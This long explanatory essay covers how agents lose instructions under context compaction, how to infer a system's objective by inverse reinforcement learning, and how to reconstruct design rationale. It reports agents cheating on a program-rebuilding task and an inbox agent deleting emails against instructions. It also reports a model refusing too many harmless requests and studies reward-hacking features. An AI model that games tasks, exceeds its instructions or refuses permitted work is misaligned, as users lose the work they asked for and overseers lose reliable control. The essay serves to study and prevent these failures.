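Stronger models lose fewer instructions in their summaries. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models on rebuilding a program from scratch, with three rules against cheating in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the models were asked to include constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

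Salle and colleagues attribute the increase to each summary building on the one before, so a lost rule cannot be recovered. This must be part of the reason, but the average may also rise because the models that compact most often contribute most of the later summaries. Chen repeated compaction a fixed number of times and found better evidence that losses compound. Violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds.

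The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 requirements before a compaction. The summaries dropped 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover requirements about what to build from its own files, but a request not to touch a folder usually leaves no trace there.

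| Study and setting | Rules still present after one compaction |
| --- | --- |
| Chen, tight summaries | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues, real software requests | 28.6% at most |
| Salle and colleagues, rebuilding a program | 69% |
| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | 75.5% or 81%, depending on the judge |

Chen's figure may be too low because one of the three judges marked every rule as missing. Even so, the rates in these studies vary so widely that an operator cannot rely on any of them and has to measure its own.

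Ordinary performance figures will not reveal that an agent has lost a rule. In Salle and colleagues' tests, more frequent compaction hardly affected the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even as rules disappeared from their summaries. The first visible sign is more likely to be that an agent does something it refused to do earlier in the session. A missing rule isn't always the cause of misbehavior, though. The agents that cheated in the program-rebuilding task began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context.

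### Putting the rule back

The simplest remedy is for the software to copy each important rule back into the context, word for word, after every compaction. In Chen's main experiment, this returned violations to 0% for all seven models. The copied rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. It didn't make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions, such as purchases below the spending limit, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full conversation.

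Chen's method works only for rules that can be quoted, and someone has to identify them first. Wang and colleagues automated this step. A small language model read each user message and copied any rule into a separate register, which the software attached to every summary. More than 90% of rules survived, and the share of two-choice test questions on which the model followed the rule rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. A register also needs a way to remove rules, or the railway's line about strikes would return after every compaction, even long after it should have lapsed.

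Restoring the text was less effective in the inbox experiment. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In at least one session, the summary had also changed a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional email, and repeating the instruction does not correct that change. Chen's agents faced a request that plainly broke a rule, while the inbox agent had to recognise that "continue" was not permission to delete. When an action is hard to undo, having the email software require the user's approval is safer than relying on the agent to remember the instruction.

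### Keeping instructions in force

Maintenance starts with deciding which text must be kept. For the refund assistant, this would include the limits on what it may promise and the link to the claim form, but not the details of each passenger's journey. Rules about how to work and what to leave alone need particular care because summaries omit them most often. The operator should put these rules in the system message if the software preserves it, and otherwise in a register. A short explanation, such as "until the lawyers decide", adds little length and helps both the model and the next person who edits the prompt.

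Each deployed configuration also needs a version number that links the model, the prompt, the summarizer and its settings, and the relevant entries in the intent record. The number should identify the current specification and, if the developer discloses it, the one used in training. If every conversation log includes this number, a team that sees strange answers can list what changed recently.

Every rule should have an owner, preferably a role such as head of claims, so that responsibility passes to a successor when someone leaves. The owner approves changes and reviews the rule on its expiry date. The Grok incident in May shows that a review process is of little use if people can bypass it, so the software should load only approved prompts.

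Finally, the team should rerun its adherence tests after every change, including a change of summarizer. Some tests should be long enough for a tester to give the agent a rule, keep it working through several compactions, and then ask for something the rule forbids. If compaction had raised the violation rate to 30%, ten independent runs would miss the problem only about 3% of the time (0.7<sup>10</sup>). If a new model will take over unfinished work, the tests should include a transcript in which the old model had already gone wrong. The tests should also include requests that the rules permit, because an assistant that refused to discuss trains at all would never break the rule about strikes.

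## Inferring a system's objective from its behaviour

An operator that inherits a system without a record of its designers' intent can still observe its behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explains that inverse reinforcement learning can be used to find a reward function under which this behaviour would make sense. Unlike inverse reward design, this method does not need a reward function that someone has already written.

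The idea of inferring a system's objective from its behaviour comes from control theory. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to 1964, when Kalman asked whether observing an optimal controller could reveal the costs it was minimizing. In the 1970s, economists took up similar questions about inferring people's preferences from their choices.

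Researchers wanted to infer a system's reward, not just copy its behaviour, because the reward can predict how the system will behave when circumstances change. A program that imitates a refund assistant could predict its answers to familiar questions. Knowing the assistant's true objective would also help predict what it would do with a new power, such as paying claims without approval.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

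The simplest reward function that fits a system's behaviour is zero everywhere. If every action has zero reward, no action is better than any other, so whatever the system does is optimal. More observation cannot rule this out. Doubling every reward or adding 10 to each also leaves the best policy unchanged, so the altered rewards fit the behaviour as well as the originals.

A more misleading kind of ambiguity arises when actions have later consequences. Suppose a help desk system can close a ticket at once, or spend one step investigating and then solve the problem. Its discount factor, the weight it gives to a reward that arrives one step later, is 0.9. These two reward functions give both options the same totals:

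| | Close at once | Investigate | Then solve | Total for investigating and solving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reward | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| Second reward | 1 | 4.5 | −3 | 4.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.8 |

The system should investigate under either reward, but the two suggest very different purposes. Someone who inferred the second reward would think the designers valued investigation for its own sake and disliked solutions.

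The second reward is the first plus a shaping term. Each state *s* has a potential Υ(*s*), which can be any number, and the shaping term adds γΥ(*s*′) − Υ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the discount factor. Here the potential is 5 while a ticket is under investigation and 0 otherwise, so starting an investigation adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 5. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng and others that such a term never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the environment.

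### Recovering a reward up to a constant

A system that always takes the best action shows which action is best, but not how much better it is than the others. Cao and colleagues therefore study agents that get a bonus for varying their choices. Such an agent takes better actions more often but still sometimes takes the others, so the frequencies of its actions indicate how much better some are than others. A coefficient λ sets the weight of the bonus.

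For an agent of this kind, they show exactly which rewards fit an observed policy π:

*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ ln π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ E[*v*(*s*′)]

Here *f*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and E[*v*(*s*′)] is the average of *v* over the states that might come next. The function *v* is the total reward the agent expects from each state onwards. The observer can choose *v* freely, and each choice gives one reward function that fits the policy perfectly.

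With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 40 numbers. The policy provides only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves 10 unknowns in the reward function, one for each state.

A second agent can supply the missing information if it has the same reward but weighs the future differently. In the help desk example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.4 would value investigating and solving at 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 under the first reward and at 4.5 − 0.4 × 3 = 3.3 under the second. Closing at once is worth 1 under either. This agent would mostly close tickets under the first reward and mostly investigate under the second, so its behaviour would indicate which reward it has.

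Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same reward can be enough to determine that reward up to an added constant, provided their discount factors or environments differ sufficiently. The observer must also know λ, both discount factors and how each environment responds to actions.

An observer can recover the reward that two agents share if their discount factors or transition probabilities differ sufficiently, but this condition was originally hard to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) reduced it to a calculation. The observer combines the two agents' discount factors and transition probabilities into one matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. With *N* states, the reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if the rank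 is 2*N* − 1. Different discount factors alone are enough only if the available actions differ sufficiently in where they lead.

Sometimes a system's objective can't be identified from behaviour, however many agents are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with a variable that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather. Training could have given the refund assistant an extra point on every sunny day, and nobody could tell from its behaviour, because the assistant can't affect the weather.

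An unknown like this is harmless if the aim is only to predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which training on a recovered reward will produce an optimal agent for a new environment, even though the reward remains ambiguous. The ambiguity matters again if the new system can influence something the old one could not. An unnoticed bonus for punctual trains could greatly affect an assistant that writes the timetable, though it would make no difference to one that answers questions.

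These results are less useful for a deployed system, because the theorem requires more than one agent, each optimal for its own environment, and an operator normally has only one. A trained network moved to a second environment keeps the policy it learned in the first, so it doesn't count as a second agent. Somebody would have to retrain it there with the same reward, and a developer who can do that usually has the reward already.

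### Separating goals from errors

So far the agents have pursued their rewards competently, apart from a known amount of randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption of competence in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*), and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it. The mathematics doesn't depend on the agent being human.

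Suppose the refund assistant pays most valid claims but turns down those that follow a strike. Its transcripts fit at least three explanations:

- It aims to pay passengers what the railway owes them, but misreads the rules on strikes.
- It aims to keep the refund bill down, and refuses wherever passengers are unlikely to complain.
- It aims to pay nobody, and is so bad at this that it usually pays.

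The third is consistent with every transcript, absurd as it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward and any policy π, some planner maps that reward to π. Their proof uses a planner that ignores its reward and always produces π. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the planner can account for the agent's behaviour there too.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Three useless explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

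| Planner | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Ignores the reward and follows π | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else |

Each of these explanations needs only a description of π and a few extra instructions. Any other explanation must also contain enough information to generate π, so it can't be much shorter.

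A similar trick is to put a minus sign in front of the reward in the explanation people would consider correct, and pair it with a planner that flips the sign back before it plans. The behaviour is identical and the program is only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish an assistant whose goal is to pay passengers from one that has the opposite goal and always acts against it.

These results hold for programming languages in which the extra instructions are short, which seems a mild requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the useless ones. Their evidence is that human errors are very detailed. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of a person would have to include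 the size of each such bias. If the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity might rule out the three useless explanations, but the reversed goal would remain.

Leike and colleagues offer the partial reply that the reward becomes identifiable if the observer can choose which tasks a person performs and assumes that the person is fully rational. Researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions about rationality, but Leike and colleagues accept that the problem is impossible to solve in full generality. On both papers' accounts, then, assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

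Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose looking for the smallest set that would let an observer infer the rest from data.

A trained system is also easier to study than a person in one way, because its developers know which algorithm trained it and how strongly that algorithm kept it close to an earlier version. This information about the planner comes from training records rather than from behaviour, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. The methods for language models depend on this information.

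### Early attempts with language models

Researchers can avoid one source of ambiguity with language models by treating a whole answer as a single action. Nothing follows the answer, so they can't confuse a present reward with a future one. The unknown number for each state becomes an unknown constant for each prompt. Researchers can also compare a model's answers before and after preference training to get some idea of what the training changed.

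Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Insights from the Inverse*, using Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million weights, tiny by commercial standards. They first trained the models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. They then paired toxic answers from before this training with non-toxic answers from after it, and fitted a simple scoring layer to score the non-toxic answers higher. The recovered scores separated toxic from non-toxic test sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

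The researchers also retrained models with the recovered rewards. The smaller model's probability of producing toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, close to the 6.7% reached with the original reward. The larger model's fell only from 23.7% to 22.3%, but the original reward had also barely reduced it (to 22.2%), so this was a weak test of the recovered reward.

Joselowitz and colleagues saved the scoring layer after each of 60 rounds of fitting and found eight versions that classified similarly well but gave quite different scores. Some mainly penalized toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. The researchers regard this as a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits a new task. But the data give no reason to prefer any of the eight, so someone who wants to know what the original training rewarded can't choose between them.

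Sorting the answers into toxic and non-toxic also determined which difference the method would search for. A team that did not know a system's purpose would first have to guess which difference mattered.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on difficult cases. Their method compares pairs of answers, one from before preference training and one from after. While fitting the score, it picks out "failures", pairs in which the current score gives the earlier answer a higher or nearly equal score. It then trains a second scoring component to separate the answers in these pairs by a wider margin. The method can find failures from the scores alone or also use labels for whether an answer is toxic.

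Patel and colleagues tested it on models with between 135 million and 410 million weights. Training one of these models on the recovered reward reduced its rate of toxic answers to about 6%, compared with 9% for standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4% for the known reward. However, their measurements of the rewards themselves give reason for caution. The table shows these measurements for one family of methods on the 410-million-weight model. The first is the chance that a preferred answer scores higher than a rejected one. The second is the distance from the known reward after adjusting for scale and constants, so lower is better.

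| Method | Ranks preferred answer higher | Distance from known reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures found from scores alone | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version that needs no labels predicted preferences best but was furthest from the known reward. The paper's text states that this version had the smallest distance, which contradicts the paper's figures.

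A likely reason is that preference training doesn't improve every answer. Models generate text partly at random, so the later model's answer in a pair is sometimes worse. Without labels, the method treats such a pair as an error in the score and adjusts the score to rank the worse answer higher. The score then becomes a less accurate description of the reward, even as it gets better at identifying which model wrote an answer.

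Patel and colleagues prove that the extra constraints leave fewer rewards that fit, and conclude that the distance from the true reward cannot grow. This doesn't follow, because the smaller set may exclude the true reward.

### Splitting a recovered reward into readable features

A recovered score is not much use to an operator if nobody can say what it measures. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, combine reward recovery with a way of breaking the score into parts. The method has four steps:

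1. Give the same prompts to the model from before preference training and the model from after it. Collect one answer from the later model and four from the earlier one for each prompt.
2. Train a scoring network to pick the later model's answer out of the five.
3. Split the score into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes another network's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. The total score is then a sum, with one contribution from each active feature.
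4. Take 100 to 500 answers that people already know to be reward hacking, and look for features that contribute unusually much to their scores.

The second step recovers a reward because of an assumption about training. Developers usually reward a model for high-scoring answers and penalize it for moving away from its earlier version. If β is the strength of that penalty and training finds the best possible policy, then the probability of answer τ to prompt *x* is

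π<sub>after</sub>(τ | *x*) = π<sub>before</sub>(τ | *x*) exp(*R*(*x*, τ)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *R* is the reward and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer that became much more common must have had a high reward. The scoring network never has to calculate *Z*(*x*), because that term is the same for all five answers and cancels when the network compares them.

Beigi and colleagues tested the recovery on Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, using five known reward models in turn. The correlation between recovered and known rewards averaged 0.89 and ranged from 0.86 to 0.91. In their introduction, they claim at least 0.89 in every case, but their results do not support this. The rank correlation was slightly lower, averaging about 0.86. When two answers were compared, the recovered and known rewards scored the same one higher 86% of the time, so they disagreed on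 about one pair in seven.

A new model trained on the recovered reward behaved very much like the original. When GPT-4 compared their answers, it preferred the new model's 48% of the time on average, where 50% would mean no overall preference. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on the same comparisons without building a separate reward, did a little better at 49.6%, but it doesn't produce a score that people can break down into parts.

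The fourth step finds hacking features by comparing each feature's average contribution on the known hacked answers with its usual contribution. Suppose a feature for restating the question usually adds 0.2 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.3, but adds 0.95 on the hacked answers. That is (0.95 − 0.2)/0.3 = 2.5 standard deviations above normal, and the method flags anything above 2. A feature for answering the question might add more, say 1.5, but if it usually adds 1.4, the method does not flag it.

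In a model that had learned to write overlong answers, this procedure flagged 22 features. GPT-4o labelled them from the passages that activated them most strongly, and they fell into four groups: wordiness, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. In a model that refused too many harmless requests, the procedure flagged 19 features, including stock refusals and hedging. When Beigi and colleagues retrained that model with a penalty on the flagged features, it refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and refused slightly more harmful ones. This is fairly good evidence that the features were involved in the excessive refusals.

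People had already collected examples of each fault, and GPT-4o took its passages from those examples, so Beigi and colleagues are too generous in saying that the method finds these patterns without anyone telling it what to look for. For overlong answers, a simple measure based on known signs of the fault also did reasonably well, ranking a hacked answer above a normal one 79% of the time, compared with 88% for the recovered features. The need for examples limits the method when nobody has anticipated the fault, as they acknowledge.

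The earlier model may be even harder to get. The railway could ask its supplier for examples of bad answers, but the supplier may have built the refund assistant on another company's model and never had access to the version from before preference training. A similar public model would be a poor substitute, because the score would reflect every difference between the two models, including those that preference training did not cause.

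### When longer answers become more common

A small example shows how much, and how little, a change in behaviour reveals. Suppose a model can give either a long or a short answer to a question. Before preference training it gives the long one 50% of the time, and afterwards 80%. Writing the equation above once for each answer and dividing one by the other removes *Z*(*x*):

0.8/0.2 = (0.5/0.5) × exp((*R*<sub>long</sub> − *R*<sub>short</sub>)/β)

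*R*<sub>long</sub> − *R*<sub>short</sub> = β ln 4 ≈ 1.39β

The long answer earned about 1.39 more reward than the short one if β, the weight of the penalty for changing the model, is 1, but only 0.14 more if β is 0.1. A weak reward with a weak penalty produces the same shift as a strong reward with a strong penalty, so we cannot infer the size of the reward from the answers alone. Beigi and colleagues leave out β when they solve their equation for the reward, which would make the gap 1.39 in both cases. This is correct only if β is 1; in general, their scoring network recovers the reward divided by β.

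An analyst also can't determine the level of the rewards from this comparison. They could be 1.39 and 0, or 101.39 and 100, because adding the same number to both changes only *Z*(*x*). Each prompt has its own unknown constant, so the analyst can't tell whether training rewarded a good answer about refunds more than a good answer about timetables.

Ratios between reward gaps are more reliable, because β cancels. If the same training raised the share of answers with a friendly ending from 50% to 90%, the reward gap for friendliness is β ln 9, or 2.20β. The reward for friendliness is then about 1.6 times the reward for length. This assumes that the two features vary independently. If friendly endings make answers longer, part of the apparent reward for length is actually a reward for friendliness.

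The percentages are also estimates. With 100 answers from each model, the 95% confidence interval for the length gap runs from about 0.76β to 2.01β.

### What training rewarded and what the designers wanted

Even a perfect reconstruction recovers only what training rewarded, which may not be what the designers wanted. The shift from 50% to 80% doesn't show whether they wanted long answers or thorough ones. They may have asked for thoroughness, and the labelers may have treated length as a sign of it. Or the reward model may have learned to score longer answers higher even though neither the designers nor the labelers preferred them. All of these histories can produce the same model and the same gap of 1.39β.

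With the refund assistant, the error could be worse. Suppose its preference training had these effects:

| Answers that | Before | After | Inferred reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are long | 50% | 80% | 1.39β |
| End on a friendly note | 50% | 90% | 2.20β |
| Mention money the railway owes | 50% | 50% | 0 |

An analyst who had only this table would conclude that the assistant's purpose was to be friendly and talkative. The designers wanted passengers to get their money, but the table shows no sign of that purpose because the labelers never rewarded it.

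The reconstruction can also miss a goal that the system pursues. If the model gave long answers 80% of the time both before and after preference training, the inferred gap would be zero. The comparison covers only the effect of that training, and the habit would have come from pre-training or an earlier round of tuning. If a model had learned to conceal a goal, that goal would be even harder to infer, because the sampled answers might not reflect it at all.

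An analyst could further narrow down what training rewarded by writing two answers to each question, a long, padded one and a short one that covers everything, and calculating how much training changed the probability of each. If the padded answers became more likely, training rewarded length itself, whereas if the short, complete ones did, it probably rewarded thoroughness.

If padding increased, most people would conclude that the designers had made a mistake, because hardly anyone wants a help desk to waste customers' time. That conclusion is probably right, but it relies on what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, in this case about what people usually want. The designers' instructions to their labelers, if anybody kept them, would be more direct evidence than any number of further answers from the system.

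## Reconstructing the purpose of a system without a record

An operator who inherits a system without an intent record usually has traces of how people built it, such as old prompts, tests, complaints and the memories of a few colleagues who were there. Because these traces date from when people were making choices about the system, they can reveal reasons that the finished system's behaviour does not.

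Suppose the firm that built the railway's refund assistant has closed. The assistant can now pay claims itself, and its system prompt contains the line "Pay claims of up to $40 automatically and send larger ones to the claims team." The railway wants to raise the limit, but nobody knows why it is $40.

### An order of work

Some evidence disappears quickly, and witnesses' memories change once they have seen documents or talked to each other, so the order matters:

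1. Copy everything before changing anything.
2. Put a date on each item.
3. Interview the people who remain, one at a time.
4. Read the tests and ask what each one protects.
5. Match changes to the incidents that may have prompted them.
6. Write down at least two rival accounts of the purpose.
7. Look for a design choice on which the accounts disagree, and check what the designers did.

The copy should include the prompt, settings, model version, training data, tests, logs, bug reports and discussions. Saving only the code would lose many of the reasons behind it. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind 63 changes to open-source programs. They found why the change was needed in 34 cases, and in 24 of those the explanation was not in the short message that developers attach to each change.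 Comments inside the code rarely helped.

Dates show which source could have copied another. Suppose the railway's handbook gives fraud prevention as the reason for the limit, the head of claims agrees, and each source is four times as likely to mention fraud if that was the real reason as if it wasn't. One source raises the probability from 50% to 80%, and two independent sources raise it to 94%. But if the head of claims learned the reason from the handbook, the probability stays at 80%.

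Interviews work better once the interviewer has a timeline. People asked "Why is the limit $40?" may think of a reason on the spot, so it is better to prompt their memory with "What was happening in the week the limit changed?" The interviewer should also ask what people saw themselves and what others told them, and show them the documents only afterwards.

Tests are useful because each one records what somebody considered the right answer. Suppose one of the firm's tests involves a passenger who makes three valid $35 claims on the same day, and the expected result is that the assistant pays all three without review. Designers who were mainly worried about fraud would probably have wanted a person to look at those claims. But a test of claims for $40.00 and $40.01 shows only that somebody wanted the limit to work.

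The reason for an unexplained change is often an earlier incident. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a developer working on OkHttp, a library that programs use to exchange data over the web, described a change as "Dropping ALPN support" without giving a reason. ALPN lets a program tell a server which protocols it can use. Linked bug reports showed that a fault in Android could make apps crash when they used ALPN.

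The railway might find that the limit rose from $25 to $40 five days after a storm left thousands of claims waiting. The timing alone is weak evidence that the storm prompted the change. If the firm edited the prompt about once a week at random times, at least one edit would fall in the five days after any given storm about half the time. The explanation is more convincing because a higher limit would also have reduced the number of claims waiting for staff.

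The railway can now compare three accounts:

| If the limit was meant to | The designers would probably have |
| --- | --- |
| Reduce losses from fraud | Sent repeated small claims to the claims team |
| Keep the claims team's workload manageable | Raised the limit when claims piled up |
| Comply with the payment company's rules | Applied the same limit to every automatic payment |

The assistant's handling of ordinary claims doesn't show which explanation is right, because all three predict that it will pay a $38 claim and refer a $45 one. The test with three claims is evidence against the fraud explanation, and the change after the storm supports the workload explanation. The payment company could still be the reason if it happened to raise its limit that week. The railway should therefore check how the designers handled other payments. If the assistant could automatically send goodwill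 payments of up to $60 through the same company, that company's rules probably don't explain the $40 limit.

### What each kind of evidence shows

For finding out why designers made a choice, evidence from the time of the decision is usually the most useful:

| Evidence, strongest first | What it shows best | Usual bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents from the time | Reasons people gave each other | Authors argue for what they want approved and omit what everybody knew |
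| Code and prompt history | What changed, and when | It rarely includes reasons, or options that nobody tried |
| Tests | Cases that somebody thought mattered | Past failures and easily checked behaviour are overrepresented |
| Training data | What the team taught the system | Teams include much of it because it was easy to get |
| Later testimony | Context that nobody wrote down | Later events reshape memory |
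| Present behaviour | What the system does now | It includes accidents of training and fits many purposes |

The order can change from case to case. If the designers wrote the training examples by hand, those examples may reveal more than the tests. If a language model generated the tests and nobody reviewed them, they may not reflect any designer's judgement.

Even an authentic document from the time can mislead, because it records what people wanted then, which they may no longer need. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes a case from the refurbishment of the B61 nuclear bomb. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, tested the bomb against requirements from the 1960s. It found that an existing plastic did not work under certain conditions and tried to develop a replacement, which added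 $11 million to the cost. The military had stopped using the bomb in some of the conditions that NNSA was testing, but it took four years to tell NNSA and formally change the requirement. NNSA then went back to the original plastic.

Later testimony has a different weakness, which is that events after a decision can change how people remember its purpose. Suppose that a year after the limit rose to $40, the railway uncovered a group of people filing false claims, and somebody wrote the handbook page shortly afterwards. The head of claims may sincerely remember the limit as a defence against fraud because it later proved useful for that. People may also remember a decision as more deliberate than it was, especially if they have had to defend it since.

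A language model's explanation of the line about $40, given with nothing else to read, is at most another possible explanation to check, not testimony about why the line was written. The railway can test how readily a model invents reasons by including some lines whose history the railway already knows. At least one of these should contain a number that somebody picked arbitrarily, to see whether the model responds that the reason can't be determined.

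### How much people and language models recover

A model that can read the surrounding documents has more to work with, and Sun and colleagues measured how well one did. They first established what people could find. Their 63 changes came from five widely used Java projects, and two researchers read 2,602 sentences from the related messages, bug reports, discussions and code comments. They labelled every sentence that gave part of the reasoning behind a change:

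| Part of the reasoning | Changes for which they found it, out of 63 |
| --- | --- |
| What the change was meant to achieve | 61 |
| Why it was needed | 34 |
| Options considered but not used | 9 |
| Side effects considered | 2 |
| Constraints on the design | 0 |

Finding no constraints in 63 changes suggests that a successor should not expect to find many, though developers could still be recording them in almost 5% of similar changes.

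The reading was slow and partly a matter of judgement. The two researchers' agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.58 to 0.79 as they refined their shared labelling rules. Labelling the sentences, settling disagreements and writing summaries took about 83 hours of work, or nearly 80 minutes per change. At that rate, a thousand changes would take more than 1,300 hours, so a team with a long history to examine should start with the few rules it needs to change.

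Sun and colleagues then built a tool, Argus, that uses OpenAI's o4-mini to find the relevant sentences and summarize them. They developed its instructions on 13 of the changes and tested it on the other 50:

| Part of the reasoning | Share of relevant sentences found | Share of flagged sentences that were relevant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the change was meant to achieve | 95.5% | 76.6% |
| Why it was needed | 91.1% | 39.2% |
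| Options considered but not used | 80.0% | 15.4% |
| Overall | 93.2% | 51.4% |

Argus missed little, but about half of what it flagged was wrong, and it did worst on the kinds of reasoning that developers record least. In one OkHttp bug report, somebody suggested a workaround, which Argus labelled as an option the developers had considered. But the app already contained the workaround, as someone explained in the next comment, so it was not a candidate for the change.

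These mistakes carried over into the summaries. Only 5 of the 50 changes had recorded alternatives, but Argus described alternatives for 9 changes that had none. It also stated a need for another 9 changes whose records gave none. Most of the worst summaries came from sentences that the tool had misread. These errors are harder to spot than pure inventions because they refer to real discussions.

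Newer models did not solve the problem. Given the same instructions, GPT-5.2 wrongly applied a label 224 times and Gemini 3 Flash 402 times, compared with 155 for o4-mini. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning models may read too much into a sentence. However, they had written the instructions for o4-mini. When they adapted them for GPT-5.2, its errors fell to 146, while Gemini's fell only to 339. The differences depend at least partly on the instructions, so a team would have to check any new combination of model and instructions against changes it already understands.

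Twelve programmers who tried the tool found its summaries useful. But they were reading about unfamiliar changes, so they may have been unable to tell a correct reason from a plausible but wrong one.

The results support having a language model search for passages and a person decide what they mean. Argus flagged 311 of the 2,280 sentences in its test, so a reader could find most of the recorded reasoning by checking about one sentence in seven. The reader would still need to look at the text around each flagged sentence.

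All these figures measure how well people and models find reasons in a record. Nobody asked the original developers whether the recorded reasons were the real ones. The study also left out chats and mailing lists, where developers may have explained more. On the other hand, the projects were public and well established, and the researchers excluded large changes and those that mixed several purposes. A company that edits its prompts in a web form, with no discussion attached, will probably have less to recover.

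### A plain purpose with missing reasons

Pittaras and McGregor (2023), in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, are more hopeful about reconstruction than Armstrong and Mindermann, who proved that behaviour fits any goal, or Naur, who claimed that nobody can revive a program from its documents. Pittaras and McGregor used the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm involving AI, to classify each system's goal, the technology behind it and the technical cause of the failure. They describe the goals as "nearly always known", even to outsiders. The technology is knowable in many cases, while the causes need expert analysis.

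In one case, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The system's goal, translation, is clear without the designers' notes. To explain the error, however, the annotators had to combine news reports with similar incidents and general knowledge of the technology. They proposed causes such as limited training data. When experts had classified about 12% of the database, they had given only around half of their labels the confidence rating "known" and the rest "potential".

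These findings are compatible with the pessimistic ones because the two concern different levels of detail. The goals in the database are broad categories such as "Translation" or "Face Recognition", and outsiders can infer them from a product's name, advertising and users. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns inference from behaviour alone. But knowing that a system translates posts doesn't show why its designers published a doubtful translation instead of withholding it, or how many errors they were willing to accept.

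The code changes that Sun and colleagues studied show a similar decline, from aims to needs to rejected options. In the railway's case, anyone can see that the assistant handles refunds. The reason for the $40 figure is much harder to find because the figure reflects a trade-off, and several different trade-offs could have produced it.

Pittaras and McGregor based "nearly always known" on their own judgement and did not measure a rate by asking the systems' builders. A broad label can also hide the disagreement that matters most. For example, an assistant designed to pay valid claims and one designed to discourage them would both be labelled "refunds".

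### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Even a complete account of what the designers knew may not be enough to reproduce what they made. The best-known example is Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76 nuclear warhead, which American submarines carry.

The factory that made Fogbank stopped work in the 1990s. When NNSA needed more of it in 2000, according to GAO, it had few records of the 1980s manufacturing process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. NNSA considered an alternative that would be easier to produce but abandoned it, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had described this kind of assumption as often wrong.

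The new factory opened about a year late, and in March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year behind schedule, and the difficulties with Fogbank had added $69 million to the cost.

GAO blames the delay mainly on poor management, including the late opening of the factory and too little use of a small pilot plant. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the warhead's nuclear components, published its own account, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", in 2009. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* summarizes that account's main lesson as the importance of the impurity.

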